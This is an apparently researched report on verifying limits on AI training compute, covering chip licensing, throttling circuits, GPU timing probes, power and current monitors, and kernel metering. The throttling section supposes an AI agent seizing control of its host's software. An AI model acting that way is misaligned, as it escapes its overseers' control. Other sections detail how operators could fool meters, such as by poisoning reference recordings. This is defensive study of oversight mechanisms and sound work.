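Offline licensing reverses the roles, so that the regulator signs and the chip stops when its allowance is gone. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a signed allowance much like the one a provider could give a tenant, but it covers a single chip and is measured in clock cycles. When the chip starts, it checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence contains the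 chip's ID number, and that the licence's serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence.

The result is a cumulative cap. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last 5.8 days at a round 2 gigahertz. If the chip performs at most 10^15 FLOP per second, as in Shavit's example, one licence covers at most 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and a developer would need 20,000 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator has issued fewer, it knows that the developer's licensed chips cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP, whatever the host's software reports. The true total would probably be well below the limit, because cycles also pass while the chip waits for data.

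Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can track them and they closely follow the time in use. In this design, a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off. It may also have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording licences, so each licence has to last a fairly long time. Owners could stockpile licences against a future ban, so the regulator might demand signed proof that they had used their old ones before it issued more.

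*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for caps measured in FLOP as part of a system for pausing large training runs worldwide. Ansari describes these caps as making the hardware halt automatically at a preset total. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready.

A meter in firmware gives an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the licensing over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data, and holds its own allowance of operations. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance is zero, the block stops the logic it controls. To get more, the block generates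 a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence valid only for that number.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. The blocks are better suited to locking a chip than to measuring its work, since each one counts only the operations that pass through it.

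### A guarantee processor

The proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) add a second processor that can apply different rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the rest of the machine. It can read all the instructions and data that pass in either direction, and some of the chip's internal state. Work that an application submits without a system call would still have to pass through it.

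The guarantee processor could count FLOP, and Ansari says the design includes a way to avoid counting the same work twice. The processor also signs the results. Enforcement is optional, so depending on the firmware, the same hardware could send a report at the limit under one rule and block further work under another. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor needs enough speed for these calculations, a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, and protection against attacks that get through the enclosure.

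Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but notes that it is also a single point of failure. Passing all of a fast chip's traffic through another processor may slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published answer to how much.

### What exists so far

The H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter, because chipmakers would not have to design new silicon. But the counters were meant for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware's interfaces. Ansari judges this approach the weakest against an operator who wants to cheat. The review suggests using adapted counters for domestic rules where providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for checking compliance between countries.

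Ansari's four-point scale runs from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Billing records and coarse power monitoring are in the top class. On-chip metering is in the third, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings come from a literature review, so they would not reflect an unpublished prototype at a chipmaker.

In 2024, Petrie guessed that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and that a more robust version would take six, but noted that the details of the chips were not public. Ansari's review two years later included no prototype, so nobody outside the chipmakers can say how well such a meter would work. The lack of a prototype is not evidence against Petrie's estimate, because only a chipmaker can sign the firmware.

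### Slowing a chip by degrees

Researchers have made more progress on how a chip might limit AI work, at least in simulation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July 2026 paper by Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University, proposes circuits that slow a GPU gradually. The circuits are meant mainly for cases where an AI agent has gained control of the software on its host. They are meant to provide a response that is milder than switching off the whole chip and that the agent cannot undo.

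Their circuits restrict the chip's internal memory, because the arithmetic units can work only as fast as data reaches them. Three of the four controls act on the L2 cache, the fast memory that all the chip's cores share. One reduces its usable size, one delays requests to it, and one limits how often it can respond. The fourth restricts access to the smaller memory inside each core. All four adapt circuits that chip designers already know, and each would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements.

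The group tested the controls on a simulated NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, running language models. These models first process the user's prompt, which involves multiplying large matrices, and then generate the answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of prompt processing by 80% but that of generation by only 3%. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond reduced the speed of generation by 80% and that of prompt processing by 3%. At their strongest settings, the other two controls reduced the speed of prompt processing by 66% and 63%. Prompt processing settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

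The controls had much less effect on six other GPU programs, except for one simulation that also relied heavily on the memory inside the cores. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. The controls' selectivity is useful on a shared machine. The tests did not include training, but training also multiplies large matrices, so it may respond much as prompt processing did.

A throttle does not count anything, and a chip running at a fifth of its speed still adds to the total. But a throttle could replace the sudden halt in offline licensing. Ansari describes a version in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when the licence expires.

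### Reaching enough chips

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop metering mechanisms in hardware, and that the chips would need another four years to become sufficiently common. Counting from April 2026, that would happen between late 2031 and 2034. In the meantime, manufacturers continue to sell chips without meters. Ansari adds that governments can impose such designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which may not last.

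Advocates reply that firmware can come first. In Petrie's plan, the same licences and approval process would later work with more secure hardware. Chips already sold could get the firmware update if they have secure boot and protected permanent memory, as public documents suggest the H100 does. The update would raise the chip's minimum firmware version so the owner could not reinstall firmware without a meter.

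The difficulty is getting owners to install the update. Petrie suggests legal compulsion, or making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future chip purchases. These incentives would work on a company that wants to keep buying chips openly, but would do little about an owner who already has enough and intends to break the rule. If accelerators last around three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, the old stock would gradually lose importance after metered chips arrived.

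### Tampering

An operator who cannot alter the firmware still has the chip and can try to attack its hardware. Shavit accepted that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relied on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Petrie's security blocks are meant to make the attack too laborious to repeat, because a laboratory that unlocks only a handful of chips after months of work gains very little computing. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, even by a secret project with a billion dollars.

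Ansari largely accepts this argument about scale. Even a state could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one by one, so the greater danger from a state is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Petrie would address this by taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against attackers who measure the circuit's power use or disturb its voltage.

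O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures with meshes and radio sensors that detect an intrusion, and responses that range from erasing the keys to physically destroying the chip. Such an enclosure has to let out the hundreds of watts of heat that an AI chip produces, and even rare false alarms add up across many chips. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every ten years, the operator would have nearly three a day. A response strong enough to stop a determined attacker would then regularly disable expensive hardware that nobody had tampered with.

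For most rules, chips that show evidence of tampering may be protection enough. A company that wants to look compliant has a lot to lose if an inspector finds a damaged chip. The risk of discovery would not restrain a government that no longer cares whether anyone finds out.

### Who holds the signing key

Licensing gives whoever signs the licences the power to decide which chips work. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several regulators must sign each licence, for example two thirds of an approved group.

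Joint signing protects better against forged licences than against refusals. If six of nine regulators have to sign, a thief needs six keys, but any four regulators can stop the chips by withholding their signatures. If only three had to sign, it would take seven regulators to block a licence, but a thief would need only three keys. Longer licences keep chips running for longer after a refusal, but they also delay a legitimate shutdown.

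The political objection is that countries that import chips would need foreign permission to run their own data centres. Ansari does not think better engineering can remove this objection. Ansari also classes shared control of training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which was built to let American agencies listen to calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns.

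*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes sharing the decision more widely. In its mathematical model, verified people who are affected by an AI agent pay to support or oppose its operation, and a formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. If support is sufficient, the system issues a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, which can never exceed a ceiling set by safety evaluations. The proposal covers agents already in use whose harms are reversible, so it does not settle who should license the training of a dangerous AI model.

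Compute accounting avoids most of this trouble, because the chip signs a report and never needs permission to run.

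## The case for measuring from outside the machine

A meter in the chip is only as trustworthy as the chip's protections. The third proposal does not require trust in either the host's software or the chip's. The party checking compliance, called the verifier, relies instead on the fact that computing takes time and uses electricity. An operator can edit a log but cannot use software to make a chip finish sooner than its circuits allow, or multiply matrices without drawing power.

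*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines how inspectors might use measurements from outside the machine. They would attach sensors, such as power meters, to the operator's machines. They would check the operator's declared work on a separate cluster they trust, for example by repeating it, and then compare the total work declared with the total estimated from the power readings. Someone would have to make and install the sensors.

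The sensors have to belong to the verifier. GPUs already report their own power draw, but the host's software collects those readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent the readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running a hidden one.

### Timing the chip's answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied whether a verifier can tell how busy a GPU is by sending it problems and timing the answers. They describe four settings, which differ in how much of the machine the verifier can trust:

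1. The verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. The operator may have modified both, so a signed statement from either proves nothing.
2. The verifier trusts a protected area of the host's processor, called a trusted execution environment. Code there can create the problems and record the answers, but it cannot vouch for the GPU.
3. The host and GPU use the vendor's confidential computing mode, such as the one on NVIDIA's H100. It keeps the customer's work private and protects some telemetry, but does not guarantee a full account of what the GPU has done.
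4. The verifier trusts the whole host, for instance because it resists tampering, but not the GPU attached to it.

Monfared and colleagues focus on the first setting, which is also the closest to a developer that owns its machines. The verifier's computer sends each problem over a network, along with a fresh random number so that the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. It then checks both the answer and how long it took. Suppose a GPU with the required spare capacity would answer every two seconds on average. If the average over many rounds is longer, something else is probably using the chip.

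This test is hard to cheat by answering early, because software can delay an answer but cannot deliver it before some chip has done the work.

### Four probes

The first probe is a proof-of-work puzzle. The GPU has to try many inputs to find one whose hash falls below a target value, and the verifier checks that input with a single hash. Monfared and colleagues chose a hash function that needs a lot of memory, so that the puzzle occupies the GPU's memory as well as its processing units. On an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU, a language model using about 2 GB of memory delayed the GPU's answers moderately, and one using about 9 GB delayed them more.

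The time needed to solve a single puzzle depends heavily on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so even an average over 100 puzzles is uncertain by about 10%.

A verifiable delay function removes most of this luck. The GPU squares a large number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, squares that remainder, and so on. Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores cannot shorten the chain. The GPU also returns a proof that the verifier can check quickly. In tests with 256 parallel chains, solving times varied much less than with the puzzles and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The squaring runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores, so the probe responds mainly to competing work on those cores.

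More than 90% of the floating-point operations (FLOP) in large language models are matrix multiplications, which modern GPUs perform in units called tensor cores. The third probe therefore has the GPU multiply random matrices. The test matrices each had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, or 0.18 seconds at the illustrative rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The verifier can check the result by multiplying the matrices by a few random vectors, which takes about 2,000 times less arithmetic. On an H100, larger language models running at the same time delayed the probe more.

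The fourth probe tests what is in device memory. The verifier fills a large part of it with random data, 60 GB in the tests on the H100. At unpredictable moments, it sends a random number, and the GPU has to compute a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. This delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, a gap that was easy to see in 550 tests. A language model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in device memory alongside the data, so loading it pushed some of the data out and caused a detectable delay.

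Monfared and colleagues measured each probe's overhead over ten minutes while the GPU was also running language models. The first three probes ran continuously. They raised the power draw, took up memory and noticeably slowed the models. The memory test ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart, so it used almost no extra power and hardly slowed the models. One late answer to the memory test is also enough to reveal a problem, whereas the puzzles and matrix multiplications need many samples. But the test's random data has to stay in memory all the time, taking up space that even a permitted model can't use. The memory test would be most practical for chips that are supposed to be idle or to run only small models.

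Monfared and colleagues call their results indicators, not proof. They set no thresholds for an alarm and report no rates of false alarms or missed jobs. The competing jobs in their tests ran language models rather than training them. A late answer shows that the GPU was busy but not what it was doing. An answer that arrives on time may have come from a different GPU, since their method of identifying the hardware can tell GPU models apart but not two cards of the same model.

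### How much computing a power meter can rule out

A power meter gives the GPU no extra work and needs no answers from it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a study from October 2026, worked out how much hidden computing its readings can exclude. They describe the power that a machine draws as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is everything else, such as idle draw and cooling. If r and P₀ were constant, the verifier could calculate the number of operations from the total energy. But the operator influences both.

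On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. The format of the numbers had the largest effect. Adding or multiplying 8-bit integers uses far less energy than doing the same with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The numbers' values also change the energy by a factor of nearly two, because the circuits switch less when they multiply zeros. The same meter reading can therefore result from a few operations that use a lot of energy or many that use little.

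The study assumes that the meter is perfect and that the operator did the work it declared, but lets the operator choose everything else. Its measure of uncertainty, β, is the largest amount of hidden computing consistent with the energy reading, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

Suppose that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and fills 42% of the A100's capacity. Depending on the data, it could honestly cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. If it actually costs 1.10, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work without exceeding what an honest run might have used. The verifier is also unsure of the overhead, by about 41 watts, which adds 0.26 to β. Hidden operations on 8-bit integers can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so the energy limit is

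β = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

Time also limits the hidden work. The declared work leaves 58% of the machine's time free, and the A100 processes 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which again gives a limit of 1.16. This is the worst case, because the energy limit is lower with less declared work and the time limit is lower with more. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work of up to 16% more than everything the machine could have done in the declared format.

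This calculation assumes that every unknown takes the value most favorable to the operator, which may not happen in any real job. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a real case, comparing an honest run with one that did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy to process, and added hidden work. Hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity passed the energy check, so the true limit for this GPU is between 0.41 and 1.16. Monitoring for longer would average out errors in a real meter but would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from how much energy the operations use.

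Further knowledge helps the verifier a lot, as the study's estimates show. Each row keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at the same clock speed and voltage | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the parts of a language model tested in the study | 0.071 |
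| The GPU was in use throughout, so its overhead cannot be that of a cold, idle card | 0.059 |

The second row is already difficult to achieve. A chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, and voltage affects the cost of every operation. If the verifier does not know the clock speed, repeating the declared work leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's frequency, but they know of no method that is ready to use. They also find that knowing only that hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, a reasonable assumption for training a frontier model, lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66.

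If the same fractions applied to a cluster that could perform 10^25 FLOP a month at full speed, a β of 0.66 would let the operator hide up to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month. That is enough to pass the EU's threshold in about six weeks, compared with 17 months at a β of 0.059. The study measured single GPUs, so it does not establish that these fractions hold for a cluster.

The figures come from one GPU model, and the study used the GPU's built-in energy counter as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the power supply would also measure power-conversion losses and the energy used for cooling, which would widen the bounds.

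### Comparing the current with permitted work

Total energy doesn't show how power rises and falls while a job runs. Each training step processes some data, computes how the model's weights should change, and then updates them. The update depends mainly on memory, so the current dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples of the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200. A classifier fitted to labelled samples distinguished training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not included in those labelled samples.

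Disguised training is harder to recognise if the classifier has no examples of the disguise. For one type of disguise, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but adding a check for the dip raised it to at least 98%. The four disguises tested reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson trained a model only on permitted work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The model flags everything else, so the verifier does not need to predict how the operator might disguise training. To collect the data, Kimpson clamped a coil around the supply cables of an H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second.

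The check divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 features of the signal's shape, ignoring its size. It scores how unusual each window is compared with recordings of permitted work. It sets the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of such recordings score above it.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that alternated with permitted work, ran alongside it, or had altered timing or power use. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, the alarm went off only when three of five successive windows looked unusual. The alarm detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

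There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The GPU was idle for nearly all of that time and generated answers for less than half an hour, so the rate on a busy machine could be much higher. Even at one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

The weak point is the reference, Kimpson's term for the recordings of permitted work that the verifier makes on the operator's own GPU. Different errors in these recordings can have very different consequences. When Kimpson left idling and prompt reading out of the reference altogether, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier will notice. When Kimpson left both out of the recordings used to fit the model but included idling in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms. The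 model scored idling as unusual, so the threshold rose high enough to allow it, which also let training through.

An operator could cause the same silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference. Adding 18 windows of training to the original 340 in the threshold set was enough to make the check miss the best-hidden run completely. Those 18 made up 5% of the enlarged set, which is the share the threshold allows to score above it.

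The verifier can test the monitor by running some training openly. This would have exposed the monitor with the incomplete reference, which flagged only 0.17% of open training windows. But after the 18 windows had corrupted the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing the hidden run. The training used in the test therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training might. The verifier also has to watch the operator while recording the reference. The recording has to cover several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of answer generation on other days.

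### Do the two power studies conflict?

Kimpson's November results are much more encouraging than the October bound, but the two studies measure different things. The October study uses only total energy to measure how much computing an operator could hide, while Kimpson's uses the pattern of the current to test whether a GPU is doing anything other than its declared work.

The two studies also assume different operators. In the October study, the operator may choose the number format, data and clock speed that best fool the meter. In the November study, the operator can run any software, but Kimpson tested only a fixed set of disguises and did not adapt them to the detector. The October study assumes that all declared work ran, while the November study depends on accurate recordings of every kind of work the operator may do.

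The two studies' conclusions are compatible. A few seconds of training can change the pattern of the current without revealing how many operations the GPU performed. The November check would probably flag some of the hidden work behind the October bound, such as multiplying zeros, because it would look unusual, though neither study tested this. But an operator that runs far more inference than it declared could escape the November check, because the pattern would look familiar. The conclusions would seriously conflict only if an operator learned to make hidden training look like permitted work. The verifier would then have to rely on total energy, which gives only loose bounds.

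The rule determines which result matters more. If a data centre may not train models at all, an alarm about undeclared work is useful even without a measure of its size. If it may train models up to a threshold, the verifier has to know how much training took place.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter for a whole data centre could reveal large training runs. In these runs, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second, and the method looks for that rhythm. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed only two readings a second. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of the runs. In a small training experiment,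 that disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

These are simulations, and the researchers had no data centre measurements to check them against. Other work with a regular rhythm could also set off the alarm, and a large energy store between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, though the verifier could put another meter on the store. The rhythm also shows only that a large, synchronised job is running. To estimate the job's size, Kimpson and colleagues return to total energy, which their earlier study found to be a weak limit.

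### Users and exact totals

An outside meter cannot identify whose work it is measuring, because the supply cable carries current for everything on the GPU. When Kimpson ran training and inference as two processes on one GPU, the check detected that something undeclared was running, but a provider would still need the kernel's records to find out which tenant was responsible. An alarm also does not prove that somebody trained a model. The check flagged non-AI work as well, and every window of a run that discarded all its updates. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation before any finding of guilt.

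Outside measurement can't give an exact FLOP count either, but it could provide a ceiling, as a provider's billing records can. If the readings showed that 1,000 GPUs had spent 30 days training, and each could perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second, the total would be no more than 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. With 10,000 GPUs, the ceiling would be 2.6 × 10^25, and the true total could be above or below the threshold. The maximum speed also depends on the number format. On the A100, it is 16 times as high for 16-bit arithmetic as for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

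Finer measurements would reveal more about the work but be more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe on each GPU would require physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. They also cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. A developer might therefore accept a slow meter on the building's power supply but refuse a fast probe beside every GPU.

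## Work submitted without a kernel call

The kernel can attribute work to a tenant, which an outside meter cannot do, but only if it detects that work. When applications submit work directly to the chip, a kernel meter must rely on what the kernel can still observe and stop.

### Three places for a meter

Host software can detect GPU work in the library an application loads, at the system calls the application uses to reach the driver, or at the command queues.

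A meter in the library is the easiest to install. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) describes how HAMi-core, an open-source tool for sharing GPUs among containers, intercepts calls to CUDA and to NVIDIA's monitoring interface. When a program asks for device memory, HAMi-core compares the request with the container's quota before passing it on. To enforce a limit on computing, it also reads the GPU's utilisation, by default every 100 milliseconds. Tools of this kind can ration computing with a "token bucket", which refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each launch of a GPU program uses up tokens, and when they run out, the next launch has to wait. This caps only the rate of computing, because the bucket keeps refilling for as long as the container runs.

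Data-centre software is adopting such limits. The KAI Scheduler, NVIDIA's software for assigning GPUs to jobs, by default only tracks how GPUs are shared, so a container can take more memory than it declared. Song (2026), in *HAMi-core and KAI Scheduler*, reports that KAI can now use HAMi-core to refuse requests above the declared amount. In his test on Google's cloud, requests within the quota succeeded and larger ones failed. He recommends that administrators always test a request above the quota, since a container may show the quota as its total memory even when the limit isn't enforced. He says the feature is still maturing.

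A library meter counts only the programs that use the library. Menychtas, Shen and Scott (2014), in *Disengaged Scheduling for Fair, Protected Access to Fast Computational Accelerators*, point out that an application can ignore a replacement library and call the driver or the device directly. They add that the count is imprecise even for programs that use the library, because the driver turns library calls into GPU work later. One call may produce several pieces of work, or none. A library meter is good enough for colleagues sharing a GPU, but a tenant with a reason to exceed its allowance could bypass the library.

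When the kernel manages the queues, a meter at its call interface works whether or not a program uses a library, because every program has to make a system call to submit work. The Linux kernel documentation's *MicroEngine Scheduler (MES)* describes this arrangement for AMD's GPUs as a legacy feature that is still the default. The driver can hold back new submissions but has less control over work that has already started, because AMD's GPUs never interrupt a kernel queue's work to run something else.

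With user-mode queues, the application makes a system call to create the queue and another to remove it. Suppose two tenants each create a queue at noon and remove it at midnight. The kernel records the same queue calls for both, even if one trains a model for all twelve hours and the other leaves its GPU idle.

### How AMD's user-mode queues work

AMD's design is a good example because the Linux kernel documentation describes it in detail. The queue is a ring buffer, a block of memory that the application fills with commands in order, starting again at the beginning when it reaches the end. A number called the write pointer marks the end of the commands the application has added, and another, the read pointer, marks how far the GPU has processed them. When the two are equal, the queue is idle. If both are at 40 and the application adds three commands, it moves the write pointer to 43. The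 read pointer reaches 43 once the GPU has processed them.

A queue descriptor holds the queue's state, including the addresses of the ring buffer and the pointers. To create a queue, the application allocates memory for the buffer and pointers, fills in a draft descriptor and passes it to the kernel driver in a system call. The driver checks the draft, translates it into the format the particular GPU engine needs, and adds the queue to the run list, the list of queues the GPU may work on.

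Each queue also needs a doorbell, which takes up 8 bytes of device addresses, so one 4-kilobyte page has room for 512. After moving the write pointer, the application writes to the queue's doorbell, which wakes the scheduling firmware on the GPU. The firmware reads the write pointer and starts on the new commands.

The firmware also decides which queue runs, using a run list supplied by the kernel driver. The GPU has a limited number of hardware slots for queues. When applications create more queues than there are slots, the firmware moves queues in and out of the slots according to their priority and time slices.

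### What the kernel keeps

The kernel keeps several powers over a queue that it does not fill.

The call that creates a queue fails if the application supplies an invalid memory address or doorbell number. A meter could also check the tenant's allowance during that call.

The kernel driver can also preempt and remove a queue. When an application frees a queue, the driver interrupts the queue's work, takes it off the run list and then deletes the descriptor. The driver could use the same operations to suspend a tenant who has reached a limit. Because the GPU can interrupt user-mode queues, they give the kernel more control in this respect than AMD's kernel queues do.

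The kernel also controls the memory mappings. It lets user-mode queues run only while all of a process's buffers are in place. If it has to move a buffer, it preempts the queues, moves the buffer, updates the GPU's page tables and lets the queues resume. It tracks each queue's own buffers and returns an error on any attempt to unmap them while the queue exists.

An administrator can set AMD's driver to allow only kernel queues, only user-mode queues, or both. Allowing only kernel queues probably doesn't affect the user-mode queues in KFD, AMD's separate kernel driver for computing, which had them before the graphics driver did. Ma (2026), in *drm/amdgpu*, reposted a patch by AMD's Alex Deucher that mentions both drivers' user-mode queues but connects the setting only with the graphics driver's. AI software for AMD's GPUs generally uses KFD, so a provider that wanted to meter every submission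 through a system call would have to block KFD too, and with it much of the software that tenants rent the GPUs to run. The setting also limits tenants only where the driver's code checks it. The cover letter for the same patches, *Kernel lockup on Lenovo P14s Gen 6 AMD Ryzen* (2026), lists a fix that makes the driver confirm that user-mode queues are enabled when an application calls the functions for them.

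Even with these powers, the kernel cannot observe much of what a queue does. According to the documentation, the kernel usually detects a hung queue only when another event, such as moving a buffer, makes it try to interrupt the queue. Since the kernel can fail to detect that a queue has stopped, it cannot be keeping a running count of the queue's work.

Direct submission in Windows, a feature still under development as of Windows 11 version 24H2, has a similar gap. Microsoft's *user mode work submission* explains that with traditional submission, the operating system has a complete view of when a GPU engine is active or idle. With direct submission, the operating system checks for progress at intervals set by a two-second timeout, and the driver can notify it sooner if an engine is ready to power down.

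Windows still has two useful ways to stop work. It can suspend a GPU context, which removes the context's queues from the hardware scheduler's list. The application can keep adding commands, but the GPU does not process them until the context resumes. Windows can also disconnect a doorbell by pointing its address at a dummy page. Writes to the doorbell then have no effect until the application makes a system call to reconnect it.

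### Why vendors chose direct access

Direct access saves the time a system call would take. A system call has to switch into the kernel and back, and the application runs more slowly afterwards because the kernel's work has displaced its data from the processor's caches. Menychtas and colleagues put the total at up to thousands of processor cycles. Submitting a request directly took 305 cycles on their test machine, or about 0.13 microseconds at 2.27 gigahertz. In three programs they studied that make many small requests, the GPU finished more than half of these requests within 10 microseconds.

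They also compared two complete systems on the same host. One had an NVIDIA card whose driver allowed direct submission, and the other had an AMD card whose driver at the time made a system call for every request. For requests lasting 10 to 100 microseconds, direct access gave 8% to 35% more throughput. The advantage rose to between 48% and 170% when the driver also did substantial processing during each call. They adjusted the requests to be the same size on both cards, but the cards and drivers came from different companies, so the kernel call may not account for the whole difference.

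The NVIDIA card was a GTX 670, a 2012 gaming card with 2 GB of memory. I/O paths, processors and drivers have all changed since then, and newer studies measure somewhat different things. *Dalek* (2025), which describes an experimental computer cluster, reports the delay between a request to launch a GPU program and the program's start. The delay was about 5 microseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 and about 90 on Intel's Arc 770. These figures include delays from the library, the driver and the hardware together, so they do not show how much time a kernel call would add.

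*SigmaTrace* (2026) measures the delay from intercepting doorbells more directly, although the GPU was writing to the doorbells of a network card. SigmaTrace is a monitoring system that diverts these writes, reads the associated commands and forwards the writes to the card. This added between 22% and 46% to the completion time of small network operations. The largest increase was for a message and its reply, which are delayed at both ends. Since the delay per doorbell is fixed, it would be a smaller share of a longer operation.

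The performance argument against kernel mediation is much weaker for large training runs than for the small, frequent requests that direct access was meant to speed up. Suppose that a kernel call adds 3,000 cycles, or 1.3 microseconds on the 2014 machine. That adds 13% to a 10-microsecond request. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP, or 2.7 milliseconds at the illustrative rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The same call then adds about 0.05%, and even less if the processor makes it while the GPU is still busy with earlier work. *Dalek* likewise describes launch delays as negligible for typical GPU work. But providers run many kinds of jobs on the same drivers, and a vendor has little reason to slow all of them to support a meter.

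Virtual machines give vendors another reason to let programs submit work without a kernel call. Microsoft expects virtual machines to benefit significantly, because a program inside one can then submit work to the GPU without sending a message to the host. This removes a message that a provider could have counted with a meter on the host.

### Catching every submission

The kernel can monitor submissions again without changes to the application, because it creates the mapping through which the application reaches the doorbell. Yan and colleagues did this on an NVIDIA A40 by modifying the open-source kernel part of NVIDIA's driver to set a watchpoint on the doorbell's address when a process maps it. A watchpoint is a processor feature, normally used for debugging, that interrupts a program when it accesses a chosen address. Each time the application writes to the doorbell, the kernel takes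 over, reads the newly submitted commands while the application waits, and then forwards the write to the GPU.

This method registered complete submissions, including those from NVIDIA's closed library. But the number of submissions is a poor measure of how much computing is done. CUDA Graphs, a CUDA feature useful in training loops, lets a program prepare a sequence of GPU programs and launch it with one call. Yan and colleagues launched sequences of up to 2,000 short GPU programs. Longer sequences needed more doorbell writes in CUDA 11.8, but in CUDA 13.0 a single write was enough for every length they tested. A meter that counted doorbell writes would therefore have recorded less use after the update for the same arithmetic. The commands for the longest sequence also shrank, from about 45 kilobytes to 2.2 kilobytes.

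Reading the commands might give a better count, but many commands in a graph launch use internal NVIDIA terms with no public documentation, and Yan and colleagues chose not to guess what they mean. They also measured performance only with the unmodified driver, so they do not report how much a permanent watchpoint would slow a program.

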